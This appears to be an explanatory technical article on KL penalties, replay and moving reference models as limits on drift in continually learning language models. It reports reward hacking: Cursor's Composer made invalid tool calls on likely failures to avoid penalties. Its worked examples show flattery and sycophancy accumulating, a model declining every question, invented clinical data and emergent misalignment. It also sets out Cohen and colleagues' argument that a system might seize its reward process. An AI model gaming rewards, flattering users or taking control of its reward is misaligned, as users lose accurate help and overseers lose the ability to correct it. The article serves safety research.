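# KL penalties, replay and frozen parameters as ways to keep continually learning language models close to their pretraining

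## Background: pretraining, continual learning and four meanings of staying close

Developers first train a large language model to predict human writing, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. For most systems, training ends at release. Many researchers want models to keep learning from their own work after that. Each further round of training can move a model away from what it learned from human text, and the model may lose much of its recognisably human behaviour. An anchor is any training method that limits this movement. A developer can penalise changes in the model's output probabilities (a KL penalty), mix old training data into the new (replay), or freeze most of the model and train only a small part.

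### From text prediction to an assistant

The weights of a language model are the numbers, billions of them in current systems, that determine how it turns input into output. In pretraining, developers run a vast number of documents through the model and adjust the weights so that, at each point in a document, it gives higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The result is a base model. Given "The capital of France is", it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws from those probabilities to continue the text. The pretrained prior is the full set of the base model's probabilities, over text and over the behaviour that text describes, before later training changes them.

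To predict text well, a model must learn more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model cannot reliably continue without some grasp of multiplication. Another example is a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some internal representation of what each character knows and wants. A persona is a character that a model has learned to portray in this way. Text on the web contains a great many of them, including real people, forum posters, fictional villains and film robots.

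A base model can serve as a rough assistant. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the model continued the pattern. Developers now change the model's weights, in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example responses and raise the probability of each one, which is the pretraining procedure with different text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and the update raises the probability of those that scored well. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a fixed copy of the model from before this training.

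RL of this kind is on-policy, meaning the model learns from outputs it has just produced. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses text from elsewhere, so the two methods penalize different things. Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* explains that the supervised loss becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an example in the dataset, so the model has to spread its probability over all the examples. RL has no such term, so a model can stop producing some kinds of answer altogether and still get full reward for the rest.

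### Learning with no set end

Continual learning adds a training stage after release. Most experiments on it train a model on a short, fixed list of datasets, one after another, and test it at the end, but a deployed model has no fixed list of tasks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats learning in deployment as a new phase of post-training with a different objective, which is to do well at whatever job the model has. In ordinary post-training, a company can inspect the training tasks and remove those that reward cheating, but it doesn't choose the tasks that users bring. The essay compares this with people at work, who may become less honest about their time if they bill by the hour, or better at manipulation if they work in sales. The analogy makes drift plausible but doesn't show how large it would be in a language model.

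The older worry is forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a model trains on something new. Researchers first saw it in small neural networks more than 35 years ago. New learning overwrites old because both use the same weights. A common measure of forgetting is the drop from a model's best accuracy on a task to its accuracy at the end of all training, averaged over tasks. Training on more text similar to the model's earlier data does little harm, as Wolfe notes, while training on data from a different distribution makes severe forgetting very likely.

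Continual learning puts a model's safety training at risk, as well as its skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its capabilities, with no barrier between them. Aggressive learning could therefore erode safety while improving capabilities.

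How much this matters depends on how far learning can move the model from the version that the developer tested before release. Bounded learning keeps the model within some distance of that version, but the bound can be tight or loose, and a limit on each update does not by itself limit the total change. Suppose a company allows only a very small change per update but makes several updates a day, each starting from the last. After a year of updates that all stay within the limit, the model may be far from the one that passed the original tests.

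### The persona selection model

The persona selection model offers one reason why distance from pretraining might matter for a language model's character, as opposed to its skill. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described it in February 2026. In their account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. That character's traits then explain much of what users see. The idea is older than the name, and they don't claim it as original.

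According to the model, rewarding a response to an input should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. The best-known example is emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned language models to put security holes into code for users who had not asked for them, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user openly requested insecure code, the same code implied something different about whoever wrote it, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

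Studies of the models' internals support the same conclusion. Researchers found a feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other work found a direction in several models' internal activity that marks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, before any assistant training.

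This evidence is good but has two weaknesses. First, much of it consists of results that researchers already knew, and explaining known results supports a theory less than predicting new ones does. Second, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, structures carried over from pretraining may be easier to find than structures that post-training creates from scratch, so current methods may overcount the carried-over ones.

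The larger uncertainty concerns RL at greater scale. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, lists as open questions how complete the account is today and whether it will still hold after longer and more intensive post-training. There is clear reason to doubt that it will, because networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman play at chess and Go through RL alone, with no human games. Any goal-directed behaviour in those networks cannot be a selection from human characters. The evidence on language models is mixed. In one study they struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mainly draws out abilities the models already have. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

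Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training to make models less similar to their base models and to allow more agency that belongs to no persona. But they also think pretraining builds flexible machinery for simulating agents, and that reusing it is probably the easiest way for a network to fit most new objectives. Reuse might stop being the easiest way for work far outside human experience, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. Their impression is that the persona account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. That impression is weak evidence about learning with no planned end, because it covers only one year of growth under a company's control.

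### KL divergence

Anyone who wants to limit drift needs a way to measure it. The usual choice for language models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every outcome x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

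Take a case with only two possible next words, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after training the new model gives 0.5 and 0.5. Then

KL(new, reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats,

KL(reference, new) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

The two numbers differ because each is an average weighted by the probabilities of the distribution that comes first. KL(new, reference) therefore gives the most weight to outputs the new model is likely to produce, and KL(reference, new) to outputs the reference is likely to produce.

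The direction of the KL penalty matters to anyone who hopes to preserve the variety of human writing. Suppose the new model drops "no" and always answers "yes". KL(new, reference) is then ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, which is smaller than in the first example. KL(reference, new) is infinite, because the new model gives zero probability to something the reference does one time in ten. So a penalty in the first direction, the usual one in RL, is small when the model loses an uncommon behaviour and large when it acquires a behaviour that the reference almost never shows.

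The divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response. Developers also average this divergence over a set of prompts, and the result holds only for similar prompts.

### Four meanings of staying close

Keeping a model close to its prior can mean that it keeps similar weights, similar output probabilities, its old abilities or its human-like character. A model can keep any of these while losing another, but people speak of them as one property.

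Distance between weights is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. More worryingly, a small update to one layer, at the place that separates requests the model refuses from requests it accepts, could make the model help with things it used to decline.

Output probabilities are closer to what users notice, but they can also mislead. If a company trains its assistant to answer English questions in German, nearly every token changes and the KL divergence is huge, yet the model may solve the same problems and be just as patient and honest as before. If an assistant instead behaves as before on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts but talks a user into a fraudulent investment on the last one, the average divergence could be tiny.

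How close a model appears to its pretraining can also depend on the prompts used to test it. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it produced the rest of a computer notebook file in which such a request might appear, much as a base model would, instead of a poem. A heavily trained assistant can still look very close to pretraining outside its chat format, but it does not always. In another of their tests, a user's message announced a coin flip to decide between a harmless probability puzzle and a plan for poisoning a city's water, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's text. It continued with the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the test, its base model typically stayed near even odds.

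Most research on forgetting measures retained abilities, because test scores are easy to obtain. But an assistant that spends a year learning from telephone sales calls could keep its scores in mathematics, law and programming while learning to flatter, hide the full price and press hesitant customers. Standard benchmarks would show no loss. A model could also forget most of its organic chemistry and remain as candid and careful as before.

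Character is the hardest of the four to measure, partly because a model's character can change and still be human-like. The sales assistant has become less pleasant to deal with, but its character is still human-like, since pretraining text is full of pushy salesmen. A hypothetical model that learned for years from machine logs and factory controls, and ended up making choices for reasons that resemble no person's, would have lost its human-like character even if it kept its test scores.

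The reference model in a KL penalty has usually been through some post-training, because RL normally starts from such a model. Staying close to the reference therefore means staying close to a particular assistant, which is different from staying close to human text. Suppose a base model, given a forum quarrel, assigns a 40% probability to the next reply being an insult, and supervised fine-tuning cuts this to 1%. A later model that also assigns 1% has zero divergence from its reference on this point, but its divergence from the base model is still about 0.46 nats. Most people would welcome the difference in this case.

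Some developers start from another company's model. Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Anchoring Composer 2.5 to Kimi K2.5 would preserve whatever the model had learned from Moonshot's training.

### Deployed systems in late 2026

The best-known assistants have kept their weights frozen after release, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) describes this as the general practice for frontier models. Telling such a model that it did well does not change its weights. Claude's apparent memories of a user are stored in a separate database, which the model can consult much like an attached file. Coding agents use notes in a similar way. Several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can share a text file named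 CLAUDE.md while they work on one task. People can read or delete such text without changing the weights the developer tested.

Cursor is the clearest exception. It first used online RL for Tab, the model that suggests code as a programmer types, and said that releasing a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collecting data from it took 1.5 to 2 hours. It then extended the method to Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Because it is so short, the training data stays fully or almost fully on-policy,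 which they believe lowers the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But the model also learned some bad habits. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because they never received a negative reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers found both problems and changed the rewards.

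These gains and faults all concern coding. Jackson and colleagues report no measure of Composer's wider character, and they don't mention a KL penalty or replay of pretraining data. The safeguard they describe is a check for regressions before each release. This can catch a sudden failure, but comparing each version with the previous one doesn't limit how far the model can move from the first version through many small changes. At full speed, a five-hour cycle would produce about 1,750 checkpoints in a year.

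It is unclear whether Composer still learns this way. Cursor has a new owner and a new name. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as SpaceX's, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the new name, Grok Build, on November 30. Composer 2.5 was still in service earlier that month, when *Cursor* (outages.live, 2026) listed a fault affecting it.

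A slower way to learn from deployment is to train a new model on usage data before its release, leaving the deployed model unchanged. For example, Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor's product, much of it showing how users work with code and software tools.

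## KL penalties toward a reference model

A KL penalty is the most common anchor in RL from human feedback. For a prompt x and a response y with reward r(x, y), the developer trains the model to maximize

J = average of r(x, y) − β KL(model, reference),

where the average runs over the training prompts and over the responses that the model itself writes. Beta is the exchange rate between the two terms. At β = 0.5, moving one nat further from the reference pays off only if it brings in more than half a unit of extra reward.

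*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied this penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for two reasons. The reward came from a second model trained on human ratings of the original model's text, so its scores might be unreliable on very different text. The raters also judged only style, such as how cheerful a passage was, so the penalty had to keep the passages coherent. The reference model was a pure text predictor, without the post-training that today's reference models have usually had.

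### The optimum under a fixed reference

The objective has an exact solution, which explains much of what the penalty can preserve. Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and ρ(y) for the reference model's probability. Then

J = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ].

Because r(y) equals β ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

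J = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into one:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective becomes

J = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*).

Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. This optimum is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then renormalized. Lambert derives the same result in the same way in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback.

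Two responses with equal reward get the same multiplier, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference. Suppose a maths problem has a terse correct solution and a chatty one, both worth 1 point. If the reference writes the chatty one three times as often, so does the optimal policy. Without the penalty, any split between the two earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't favour the original split. This is the strongest argument for using a KL penalty to keep human-like variety.

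Where the reward is not indifferent, the result depends on beta. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 1% of its responses, a flattering response earns 1 unit more than any other, and β = 0.5. The multiplier is exp(1/0.5) = e², about 7.39. Flattery then has a weight of 0.01 × 7.39 = 0.0739, against 0.99 for everything else, and its share is

0.0739 / (0.0739 + 0.99) = 6.9%.

More training does not raise this figure. A model at 6.9% has reached the optimum, where any further flattery would increase the KL penalty more than the reward.

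In practice beta is often much smaller. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives 0.05 as the setting in open-instruct, an open-source training library. At that value the multiplier for a 1-unit advantage is e²⁰, or about 485 million. If a behaviour with that advantage appeared in one in a million of the reference model's responses, it would appear in 99.8% of the optimal policy's responses. Some algorithms rescale rewards, so values of beta from different systems are not directly comparable. But when beta is small relative to the reward, a penalty toward a fixed reference does little to guarantee that the model stays close to it.

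A model trained with a small beta may still stay fairly close to its reference because training ends before it moves further away. Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the optimal reward for one of their tasks. After two million training samples, their model was still well short of it, and longer training closed most of the gap. In continual learning, training doesn't stop, so a developer can't rely on early stopping to keep the model close to its reference.

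### Estimating the divergence from samples

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence from responses the model has just generated. In Lambert's description, the trained model and the reference model both process the same tokens, and the code looks up the log-probability each assigned to every token in the response. It then subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities from the trained model's and adds up the differences. The average of these sums over many responses approximates KL(model, reference).

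The yes-or-no example from the background section shows how noisy this is. The reference gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the new model gives it 0.5. A sampled "yes" contributes ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59, and a sampled "no" contributes ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. These average to the true value of 0.51 nats, but each is far from it and one is negative.

Many developers use another formula, k − 1 − ln k, where k is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained model's. In this example it gives 0.21 for "yes" and 0.81 for "no", with the same average and less scatter. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular RL algorithm that grades each response against others to the same prompt, uses this version. But GRPO reuses samples from a slightly older copy of the model, which requires a correction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized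 Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO leaves this correction out of its KL term, so the penalty applied during training is not quite the one in the stated objective.

A more basic limitation is that the estimate covers only the training prompts. If a company trains a model on programming tasks, training never compares the model with the reference on a message from someone whose father has just died. The penalty does nothing to preserve the model's replies to that message, though they may hardly change anyway. The estimate also covers only responses the model still writes, so the penalty can do little to bring back a kind of answer that has almost disappeared.

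### Choosing beta

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that training runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust beta. At each step t the controller computed a relative error, cut off at 20% in either direction, and changed beta in proportion:

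e(t) = clip( (KL(t) − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 ),

β(t+1) = β(t) × (1 + 0.1 e(t)).

Beta, which sets the strength of the penalty, rose when the model's KL from the reference was above the target and fell when it was below. Beta could change by at most 2% per step, so doubling it took at least 35 steps. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful text over 24-token continuations, a generous allowance of 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token.

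With a fixed reference, the controller targets a total distance, whatever the size of the reward, because beta rises for as long as the model is beyond the target. This comes closer to bounding the update than a constant beta does, at least on the training prompts. But the target is not a hard limit, and the controller can react badly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), one run with an adaptive beta moved so far from its starting model that the penalty came to outweigh the reward, which then began to fall midway through training. The same algorithm without KL control reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence.

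Other developers chose a constant coefficient by trial and error. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's predecessors to ChatGPT, reports that human ratings were best with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Lambert says developers have generally returned to small constant values since the early controllers. Many recipes for reasoning models, including DAPO, now have no KL penalty.

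### What changes when the reference moves

Suppose the developer trains the flattery example to its optimum, makes the resulting model the new reference, and trains again with the same reward and the same beta. The first round multiplies each original probability by exp(r/β). The second round starts from those probabilities and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds, leaving out the renormalization,

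π_n(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(n r(y)/β).

This is exactly the optimum of a single round against the original reference with beta divided by n. In the example, with β = 0.5, the numbers move quickly:

| Rounds | Flattery, fixed reference | Flattery, moving reference | KL from the previous round's model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 0.08 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 2 | 6.9% | 36% | 0.34 nats | 0.99 nats |
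| 3 | 6.9% | 80% | 0.42 nats | 3.20 nats |
| 4 | 6.9% | 97% | 0.12 nats | 4.32 nats |

Each round moves the model at most 0.42 nats from the previous version, but after four rounds it is more than 4 nats from where it started. Because the fourth step is one of the smallest, a developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would see the change slowing down just as the model's responses had become almost all flattery.

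A moving reference therefore limits how fast a continually learning model drifts, but not how far. Even a behaviour that starts at one in a million passes 50% in the seventh round, given the same advantage and beta. Small advantages also add up. If flattery earned only 0.05 more than other responses, a fixed reference would hold it at about 1.1%, which few people would notice. With a moving reference, it would pass 50% after 46 rounds. On a five-hour cycle like the one Cursor described for its coding model Composer, that would take less than ten days if every round reached its optimum.

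The rewards can differ between rounds. The exponents still add up, so a behaviour that gains in one round and loses equally in the next ends where it began, while behaviour that the reward consistently favours keeps gaining. Random noise in users' feedback therefore tends to cancel out, but any steady bias, such as a slight preference for being told one is right, accumulates.

A developer could keep the total bounded by raising beta after each round. If beta doubles every time, the exponents sum to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, and flattery in the example never passes 36%. But the model then learns less from each round and eventually almost nothing, which defeats the purpose of continual learning.

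Real training rounds stop before the optimum, so the formula may not describe them. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. They trained the model for eight rounds with β = 0.375 and replaced the reference between rounds. In one task the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, and in the other it chose among the steps of a physics solution. The options were few enough that they could sample each choice thousands of times and compare the frequencies with the theory. After they fitted one correction factor per task, the predicted and measured changes in probability had correlations of 0.76 and 0.89.

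The correction factors imply that eight real rounds moved the model about as far as 2.6 ideal rounds in the first task and 2.3 in the second. Incomplete training slowed the accumulation but did not stop it. With a much stronger penalty, at β = 1.5 or more, the factor was close to 1, so each round moved the model nearly as far as an ideal round would. Song and Zhu also tested the model trained on safety tests on the physics task, and its choices there had barely changed. These are toy tasks with a handful of possible answers, and eight rounds is a small number, but this is the most direct test of the multi-round formula among the results here.

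### Why developers move the reference

The usual reason for replacing a fixed reference is that it eventually stops the model from improving. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training on tasks with checkable answers stalls after a few hundred steps, because the divergence from the fixed reference grows until the penalty dominates the objective. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) addresses this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and clearing the optimizer's state, the running statistics that shape each update. When the goal is to keep a model near its starting point, however, the stall is an intended effect of the penalty.

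Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe such training run by run in *Scaling Up RL*, a technical report from NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic and instruction-following, with β = 0.0001. Towards the end of the first run, scores on programming contests dropped sharply. The researchers reset the reference and the optimizer and continued with the same settings, and the validation scores rose again. Over eight runs, they made further resets when progress stalled or scores fell. The final model beat the original by 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

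It is hard to tell how much of this came from moving the reference, because later runs also added new training data, a penalty for responses that failed to end, and more samples per problem. The second run gives the clearest evidence because it used the same settings as the first, but its reset also cleared the optimizer state. All the reported gains are in skills. The divergence is zero by definition right after each reset, so the usual monitoring curve no longer shows the distance from the original model.

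In a paper at ICLR 2026, Zhang and colleagues replace the reference routinely. Their method copies the current model into the reference at a fixed interval of steps, or whenever a running average of the divergence per token passes a set limit. The second rule, like the controller of 2019, reacts to a divergence that has grown too large, but it moves the reference to the model instead of strengthening the penalty to bring the model back. Zhang and colleagues want to keep each update stable without tying the model to its first checkpoint. The method also saves memory, because the code can store the reference's probabilities when it generates the samples and doesn't have to keep a second model loaded.

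They report gains of up to 6 percentage points over DAPO on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The largest gain was on the 2025 problems, where one variant scored 50.7% at the end of training against DAPO's 44.7%. Six points is about two of the competition's 30 problems, though each score averages 32 attempts. Another variant did worse than DAPO on the 2024 problems, with 45.4% against 54.4%. The method also corrects the KL term and limits extreme updates in a new way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the moving reference. It shows that a KL penalty need not reduce performance, provided the reference can move.

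*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for resets. It constructs a problem in which the starting model already gives the best response at least one time in six. Under a basic RL algorithm, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of that best response falls almost to zero, and recovery takes an exponentially large number of steps. A penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this, because beta has to be small for the model to reach a high reward at all, and a small beta has little effect until the probability has already collapsed. With resets, the developer can use a strong penalty in every round, because it limits only how far the model moves in that round.

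For a class of simplified models, Huang and colleagues prove that training with resets reaches the highest reward efficiently. They also prove that, on most prompts, the best responses stay at least half as likely as they were at the start. A moving reference can therefore preserve the good answers the pretrained model could already give. But the guarantee covers only the responses with the highest reward. The probability of all other responses shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on, which is the intended result in this theory.

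Resetting the reference model during training can work better than lowering beta, even if n rounds with a moving reference have the same optimum as one round with beta divided by n. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a task of summarizing Reddit posts in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and found no value of beta that matched the resets. For a model with one billion parameters, a larger reward model used as a judge rated its summaries above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty.

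Their explanation is that when training continues after the reward has levelled off, the model tends to settle where small changes in its weights make little difference to the reward, and that the reward model's scores are more accurate there, so the next round starts from a better place. They therefore reset on a schedule and train past the plateau, whereas ProRL resets once progress stalls. However, resets made no difference for one of the four models on the summarizing task, and on a broader set of instructions an ordinary KL penalty did better at the largest size they tried, 52.8% against 49.2%. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into the formula. It describes where repeated rounds lead if each one finishes, but two methods with the same endpoint can produce quite different models along the way.

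### When the penalty stops holding

A KL penalty can also fail to constrain a model even when its reference is never reset. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a scoring rule meant to discourage made-up answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses several points, and declining to answer earns 0. A perfectly rational model would answer whenever it was confident enough. They showed that a model in training may instead learn to decline every question, and that the KL penalty doesn't prevent this.

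The reason lies in how the penalty acts on a choice between two options. Let p be the probability of answering, and let v be the internal score that determines it, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). If the reference has score v₀, the slope of the KL divergence with respect to v is

p(1 − p)(v − v₀).

The last factor grows as the model moves away from the reference, but as the model stops answering, p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero faster than the last factor grows. Because p(1 − p) also multiplies the effect of the reward, neither the reward nor the penalty noticeably influences the model once it almost never answers.

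The total KL penalty for declining every question is also small. If the reference answers 88% of questions, the divergence is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1 nats. At β = 0.01, this reduces the reward by about 0.02, much less than a single wrong answer does. A penalty in the opposite direction, KL(reference, model), would grow without limit as the probability of answering, p, approached zero, and would keep the model answering some of the time.

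Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weights model, on trivia questions. They tracked 500 questions from a group that the model usually answered correctly. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge. By the end of training, the measured force of the penalty was essentially zero. In a single run with a larger model, the same collapse lasted roughly 6,000 steps before the model began to answer again.

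The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, declining is a separate action, and the decision whether to answer depends on something that many questions share. Che and colleagues built their training data to meet the first condition, and when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. Many developers will never run into this exact problem, but continual learning makes recovery harder if the developer resets the reference after such a collapse, because the KL penalty then measures divergence from the silent model. If that model answers one question in 50,000, a return to answering everything would have a divergence of ln(50,000), or about 10.8 nats, which is five times the divergence of the original collapse.

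## Why a small KL divergence can still allow unwanted behaviour

A small KL divergence is an unreliable sign that a model still behaves like the people whose writing it learned from, although developers often rely on it. The divergence depends only on how rare a behaviour was in the reference model, and some harmful behaviour is only moderately rare there.

### The cost of a rare behaviour

Suppose a developer takes a reference model ρ and keeps only the responses that belong to some set S, such as responses in the voice of a con man. Let p be the total probability that the reference gives to S. The new model π drops everything else and scales up what remains, so π(y) = ρ(y)/p for every response y in S. Each response it writes is 1/p times as likely as before, and therefore

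KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) = ln(1/p).

No other model that always stays within S has a lower divergence. If the con man accounts for one response in a million, this divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.014 nats per token. Ziegler and colleagues allowed at least 0.25 nats per token, though for much shorter passages. At that rate, a 1,000-token response could have a divergence of 250 nats, enough to allow behaviour with a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁸.

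Most of the KL divergence comes from early in the response. Once the opening lines plainly belong to a con man, the reference model also predicts more of the same, so the remaining tokens add very little. The average divergence is also much smaller if the model behaves this way only some of the time. A model that plays the con man in one response out of a hundred has an average divergence of only 0.08 nats per response.

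A KL penalty treats a limerick and a fraud the same if both had a one-in-a-million probability before training and become equally likely after it. A KL limit therefore keeps a language model close to human text as a whole, including its rare and bad characters. If the persona selection model is right, the language model has already learned these characters, and later training could select one of them while the model remains entirely human-like.

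Whether it does so depends on the reward. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work out a simple case in which an automated judge overrates one rare kind of bad response. If the judge prefers these responses by a margin g, they make up at least half of the optimal model's output whenever

β ≤ g / ln( (1 − p)/p ).

If p is one in a million and the margin is 1, the threshold for beta is 0.072, and developers often set beta lower. A developer who checked the judge on ordinary samples would find almost nothing wrong, because the judge errs on only one response in a million.

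The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Dandapanthula and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and let it choose only between the correct answer and the user's. It chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. With β = 0.25 and a judge that rewarded agreement, they calculated that the exact error rate at the optimum was 37.7%. They also trained a smaller model to write clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded notes for recording vital signs. Although they had first corrected the judge with eight labelled notes from the untrained model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%.

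### Cohen and colleagues' argument

In those experiments, the reference model already showed the unwanted behaviour, at a rate that a patient tester could have measured. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general argument, which covers the case where the people who produced the training data would never do the harmful thing.

The argument starts from the fact that the reference model only imitates the trusted people. Suppose these people never threaten a customer, but the reference model, having learned from a finite sample, gives a threat a probability of 0.1%. KL(people, reference) is then about 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A new model that matches the reference exactly, including making threats 0.1% of the time, has zero divergence from it. But KL(new model, people) is infinite, even though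 both divergences from the reference are small, because the new model sometimes does what the people never do.

The next premise is that a good imitator has to stay uncertain in situations it has not seen. A predictor might have ten years of a nurse's records, none from a night when the power failed. It can't rule out that she would walk out during a power cut, even if she never would, so it gives that some probability. If the reward favours walking out, reinforcement learning can then find that action and make it more likely.

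Cohen and colleagues also argue that an ideal predictor gives more probability to simple explanations, so it should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour in a new situation. "Do whatever maximizes this reward" counts as simple because a short program can express it. The imitator should therefore give a reward-maximizing policy more probability than the policy's strangeness would suggest.

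This matters only if maximizing the reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, because any reward a developer can write down is imperfect, and a capable enough system might get the highest reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) support this assumption in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, highly competent pursuit of a fixed objective ends in catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They also find that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable outcomes, as one would hope a KL limit would.

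### The theorem

The formal version uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that no computer can run. It assigns every program that could be producing the data a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. It then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well.

According to the theorem, whenever an event happens for the first time, some policy can exceed any given reward level below the maximum achievable while staying close to the imitator from then on. The bound on the policy's total KL divergence depends on the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and a number that encodes the target level, plus a small constant. It doesn't depend on how safe the trusted people were or how long the policy will run.

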